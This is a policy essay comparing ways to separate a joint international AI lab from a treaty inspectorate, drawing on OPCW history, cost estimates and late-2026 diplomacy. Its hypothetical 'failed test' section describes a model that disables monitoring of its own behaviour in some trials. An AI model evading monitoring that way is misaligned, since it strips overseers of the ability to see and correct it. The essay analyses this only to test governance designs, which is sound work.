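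Staged release is a compromise between publishing and withholding. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, from the smallest version in February to the full model in November. It looked for misuse between releases but found no strong evidence of it. In August, two recent graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model. Staging allowed a few months of caution, which may be all it can do when others can repeat the work.

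If the lab discovered a training method that made smaller sites useful, it could tell the inspectorate first, then vetted labs, and the public only after inspectors had begun watching those sites. Each step would add people who might leak the method, so the delays would have to be short.

### Would rivals find the same methods anyway?

Supporters of a joint lab can reply that its discoveries do little extra harm, because other labs would soon make the same ones. If so, a leak sets inspectors back only by the time the other labs would have needed. For example, if the lab's tenfold saving leaks at once, but competitors would have published the same method six months later, the hidden project gains six months rather than 27.

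This is a good argument when applied to a lab like EFAI, which has many legal competitors. Hassabis's six-month estimate for open-source developers also supports it. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, so at least some methods don't spread quickly.

The argument is much weaker for an exclusive lab, because the treaty would forbid the large experiments that might lead others to the same discovery. The lab could then be the main source of new methods for everyone, including cheats. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan chose the model's settings to fit an assumed scenario and did not measure this share, but it shows how much leaks from the lab could matter. However,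 the discoveries that only an exclusive lab could make would tend to need large runs, which would limit their value to a small project.

A joint lab could also give inspectors early warning. Suppose its tenfold method takes a year to reach a hidden project. If states can lower the threshold within six months, inspectors have six more months to register the smaller sites before the project gets the method. If states need two years to negotiate the change, the project can use the method for a year before the threshold is lowered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects states to renegotiate such limits continuously, and notes that a country able to make its own chips could refuse to comply.

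Suddenly cutting the threshold tenfold would also reveal that someone had found a tenfold saving, much as the missing papers did in 1942. States could avoid this by agreeing in advance to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule. Meanwhile, inspectors could privately use the lab's warning to decide where to look.

The lab would have to measure and report its own progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure theirs every few months. They rarely share the results, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. A treaty could require the joint lab to tell inspectors every quarter how much computation it needed to reach a fixed set of test scores.

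The lab might not report its discoveries honestly. Under Forethought's plan, the organisation that owned the lab could change the threshold as methods improved, so exaggerating a discovery would give that organisation an excuse to tighten the limit on its rivals. A lab that wanted to avoid new security rules might instead play a discovery down. To check the lab's claims, inspectors would need enough chips of their own to repeat some of its comparisons.

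## How could the two bodies be separated, and at what cost?

A separate inspectorate with enough chips and experts to check the lab's claims would cost more than a department inside the lab, and it might take longer to act. Governments would have to decide how much independence was worth the extra money and possible delay. Their options would range from keeping development and inspection in one organisation to setting up an inspectorate and no joint lab.

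### Five ways to divide the work

No published proposal specifies every detail, so this table assumes a plausible set of rules for each design. In the host-state design, the host country licenses the lab, as France does with ITER, while the international inspectorate monitors everyone else.

| Design | Who appoints leaders | Who pays | Who can halt the lab | Who hears appeals | Who receives reports |
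|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body, separated internally | One council appoints the director and a safety board | One budget, with a fixed share for inspection | The director or the safety board | The council | The director and the safety board |
| Two bodies, one council | The council appoints both heads | The council sets both budgets | The council, on the chief inspector's advice | The same council | The council |
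| Two independent bodies | Each treaty's members appoint their own head | Each treaty's members pay separately | The chief inspector for 30 days, then the inspectorate's council | An independent tribunal | The inspectorate's members, with a public summary |
| Independent inspectorate, host-state regulation of the lab | The lab's owners, the inspectorate's members and the host state each appoint their own | Each pays for its own body | The host state's regulator | The host state's courts | The regulator, which publishes its decisions |
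| Inspection without a joint lab | The inspectorate's members | The inspectorate's members | No joint lab to halt. Governments can stop companies | National courts | The inspectorate's members |

The most detailed plan for separating inspectors inside one organisation is for a purely American project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes giving a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse new training runs. One team would manage the risks and another would estimate their size. Staff could challenge decisions through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to record and resolve each complaint.

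Congress would give that board its authority, so its members would have some protection from a president who wanted to move quickly. An international organisation has no second branch of government. Its council would own the lab, appoint the safety board and decide whether to reappoint its members.

### A failed test with a week to spare

A hypothetical case helps compare the designs. Researchers at the joint lab want to use a new model to speed up their own work, but in 6 of 200 trials the model switches off the monitoring of its behavior, and the rules allow no such failures. A proper repair would take two months, and the lab expects a national project in a state outside the treaty to overtake it in a week. In the design without a joint lab, the model belongs to a company in a member state.

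| Design | Who learns of the failure | Who can stop the work | Where pressure enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, separated internally | The risk team and the director, the same day | The director or the safety board | The director can call the test faulty and order another |
| Two bodies, one council | Resident inspectors the same day, delegates soon after | The council | Delegates have paid for the lab and fear losing its lead |
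| Two independent bodies | Resident inspectors the same day | The chief inspector | States that belong to both bodies can threaten the inspectorate's budget |
| Independent inspectorate, host-state regulation of the lab | The regulator, when the lab asks to use the model | The regulator, by withholding permission | The lab's other owners can lobby the host government |
| Inspection without a joint lab | The company, then its government, then the inspectorate | The company's government | The government may see the company as its best hope in the race |

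A single organisation could act fastest. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause, and sending warnings through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even after a fast warning, though, the director could delay a decision without overruling the safety board, for example by asking for a second round of tests that will finish the following Monday. Researchers may be using the model in the meantime.

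If the two bodies share a council, what happens after a failed test could depend on the rule that applies when delegates can't agree. Suppose a council of nine needs six votes for any decision, and each delegate is equally likely to vote either way. If six must vote to halt the lab, a halt passes about 25% of the time. If a failed test halts the lab automatically and six must vote to restart it, the halt stands about 75% of the time. Real delegates influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the voting rule could matter as much as who sits on the council.

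An independent chief inspector could issue a temporary order stopping the work by Tuesday. The lab would appeal, but a tribunal would struggle to hear technical evidence within six days, so the order would stay in force that week. This gives the chief inspector a lot of power on little evidence, so the table limits the order to 30 days. The inspectorate would also need staff stationed at the lab, because otherwise it would rely on the lab to report its own failure.

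A host-state regulator could set a hold point, as the French regulator did at ITER, so that the lab could not use the model until it passed the test. Nobody would then need the courage to order a halt. But if the lab has a data centre in another country, it could avoid the hold point by copying the model there, and the international inspectorate would have no authority over the lab in this design. The treaty could prevent this by making the licence cover every copy of the model.

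Without a joint lab, inspectors could treat every AI company the same way. But if they found a fault in a company's model, they would depend on that company's government to make it stop using the model. A government that feared a rival might instead tell the company to keep using the model while fixing the fault.

None of the five designs can stop the rival, because the treaty doesn't cover it. If it did, inspectors could also check whether the rival was really a week ahead. They might find that it had problems and needed another four months, which would give the lab much less reason to hurry. An independent inspectorate could say publicly that both projects must wait, without revealing what it had seen. In a combined organisation, the lab's director might learn how far behind the rival was, so the rival would have a good reason to keep inspectors out.

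### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an inspectorate that operates without a development lab. It began work in The Hague in 1997 to enforce a treaty that bans chemical weapons. It trains chemists from member states and has a laboratory for analysing samples, but it has no products or research programme that would suffer if an inspection went badly.

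The OPCW's largest achievement was to verify the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, everything its members had declared. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The OPCW did not have to persuade a parent organisation to accept the loss of a valuable programme. However, the states that owned the weapons had already agreed to give them up, which made its job easier than stopping a government from building something it still wants.

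Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014 the declared stock had left the country. But chemical attacks continued, and inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. In 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal in the Security Council.

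The OPCW's members got around the Security Council veto in June 2018, when they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia and Syria are both members, but neither could veto these decisions because no member has a veto there. The OPCW still did not remove the remaining weapons or punish anyone, which would have required action by the Security Council or the governments themselves.

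Russia has been harder to deal with. It failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023 but remained a member of the organization. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia's army had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not then officially investigate the alleged violations. Later that year, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a riot-control gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans in warfare, but it did not say who had used it.

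No state has ever asked the OPCW for a challenge inspection, its strongest power, in which inspectors visit any site at short notice. Once a member requests one, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. But a government that wrongly accuses another will look foolish, and the accused may retaliate. An AI treaty could let the chief inspector order such visits, so that no government has to make the accusation.

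Independence from a lab also didn't protect the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani. In April 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, led a successful campaign to dismiss him. Washington accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. An international tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful the following year, but by then he had a successor. The head of an AI inspectorate would be safer with a single fixed term that only a court could end early.

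### What separation would cost

The financial cost of separation is probably its smallest drawback. If the lab paid its researchers €400,000 a year, matching that salary for 100 technical experts would cost the inspectorate €40 million a year. CFG would spend €10 billion or more a year on computing, and chips worth 1% of that would add another €100 million. The total is about 1.4% of that computing budget, though well above the OPCW's total spending.

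A major drawback of separating the two bodies is that they would compete for scarce safety researchers. If 100 of the best became inspectors, some would duplicate the work of the lab's own safety staff, and the lab might make more mistakes without their help. Some duplication is useful because a second team can catch what the first missed, but governments should still count it as a loss.

The OPCW uses a network of national laboratories so that it doesn't have to employ every kind of expert itself. Laboratories must pass regular tests to stay in the network, and the OPCW sends samples from suspected attacks to at least two laboratories. Government AI institutes could do the same job, with two of them testing each model separately. This would work less well for the newest models, because an institute may be looking at behaviour that nobody outside the joint lab has seen before, whereas a chemist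 can compare a sample with nerve agents that scientists have known for decades.

Separating the two bodies would also delay inspections. The OPCW must give 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, and the state can then keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, a total of five days. If an AI inspectorate used the same timetable after Monday's failed test, its staff might not enter the lab until Saturday, two days before the rival was due to overtake it. Resident inspectors would avoid most of this delay, but the two organisations would still argue about what the test results meant.

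A separate inspectorate would have fewer benefits to offer prospective members. The IAEA attracted members with technical help. The OPCW relied partly on trade restrictions. Since 2000, its treaty has barred members from trading with non-members in certain weapons-related chemicals, many of which also have industrial uses. The organisation has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

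That record suggests states don't need a share in a lab before they will accept inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly allow sales of advanced chips only to members, if the countries that design and make the chips joined. It could also offer computing power. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Inspectors could watch shared pools fairly easily, since the owners would have little reason to hide them. Many governments would still value access to chips less than access to the best models.

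### Would inspection work better without a joint lab?

Dropping the joint lab would remove most of the conflicts. Inspectors would have no sister project to favour and no exempt training runs to judge. Companies could show inspectors trade secrets without worrying that the inspectors' director also ran a competitor, and no joint lab would produce new methods that might leak to hidden projects.

The joint labs that governments can build now might also do little for safety. With EFAI's budget, a lab would probably trail the leading companies and add one more competitor to the race. To replace that race, a lab would have to absorb those companies, with American and Chinese consent. Governments willing to go that far would presumably also accept common limits and inspectors, which need far less money and no merger. Negotiating over who hosts the lab would then take time away from agreeing on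 the limits and inspections that stop dangerous projects.

States made a similar choice when they agreed to protect the ozone layer without first building a joint laboratory. The convention they signed in 1985 set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987, and later amendments tightened them.

But the ozone agreement worked partly because chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. Frontier training has no obvious substitute for a government that hopes advanced AI will cure diseases or strengthen its army. As training got cheaper, more people would be able to break a ban on it each year, and more might want to.

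The main argument for giving forbidden research a lawful outlet is that a ban may not last. Wasil points out that the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran two years after it took effect, and that compliance with agreements tends to rise and fall. He thinks an AI agreement should aim to make time for safe research, not to delay advanced AI forever. If a ban collapses after ten years and nobody has learned how to control stronger systems, the world will have gained ten years but may be no better prepared for what follows.

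The chemical weapons treaty has lasted much longer than ten years, which counts against the idea that bans need an outlet for some of the banned work. But chemical weapons are a poor comparison, because most armies had decided they were not very useful and no company was making a fortune from them. Even this treaty also allows some work on the banned substances. A member may hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, and must declare what it makes.

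An AI treaty could let research continue without a joint frontier lab. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier work. Ordinary laboratories could resume most experiments without joining a shared institution. An AI treaty could likewise let licensed laboratories study existing models, and permit larger training runs once someone had shown that the precautions worked.

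Supporters of a joint lab can answer that some dangers appear only in more powerful models, so research on existing ones will eventually stop being informative. If so, somebody has to build a stronger model under supervision, and a joint lab may be a better choice than one country or company. The argument depends on how far lessons about controlling today's models apply to much more capable ones, a technical question that nobody has settled. It is a better argument for adding a joint lab later, under inspectors who are already at work, than for building the lab first.

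Inspection without a joint lab also depends entirely on whether inspectors can find violations. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that they couldn't, because bomb materials leave measurable traces while AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would let companies release products in stages, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Work on how to track chips has since weakened their objection to inspection for very large training runs, but it still applies to small, efficient ones. A joint lab wouldn't solve that problem, and its discoveries might make it worse.

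### What politics allows in late 2026

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for something close to an inspectorate. At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, he called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The UN's own news service reported a more modest request, that states "begin discussions" on a framework that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

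The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of these reports mentions a joint lab, so his appeal best fits inspection without one. But "oversight" could mean anything from inspectors with a right of entry to a committee that reads companies' reports. He leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke.

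The United States and China have agreed to much less. After a summit in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts). Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. If the rival in the invented incident were Chinese, an American official could use the channel to propose that both projects wait. But neither government has promised to report a failed safety test or to let the other check.

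Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks. China's account described no specific safety mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he said American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

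A government that regards its AI lead as a defence is unlikely to share its best models with the country it is defending against. For now, that rules out a joint lab that includes both the United States and China, whether or not it is combined with an inspectorate. An American-led lab for allies remains conceivable, but the United States would have to accept limits on its own companies. An inspectorate that included both powers is also out of reach at present, although it would demand less of them because each could keep its own lab.

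Europe can adopt host-state regulation without asking either power. EFAI's members could make independent safety tests a legal condition for using its most capable models, and assign those tests to a regulator that does not help fund the lab. The European Commission is poorly placed to be that regulator because it helped start EFAI.

The countries that signed the September statement could also begin inspecting their own data centres, which would train inspectors and test the procedures before larger powers joined. They also have some influence over foreign companies. In a video message to the Barbados summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets. Governments could similarly require any company selling frontier models in their countries to admit inspectors. This would put pressure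 on American and Chinese companies even if their governments had not signed a treaty, but a company could avoid the requirement by keeping its most dangerous model for its own research.
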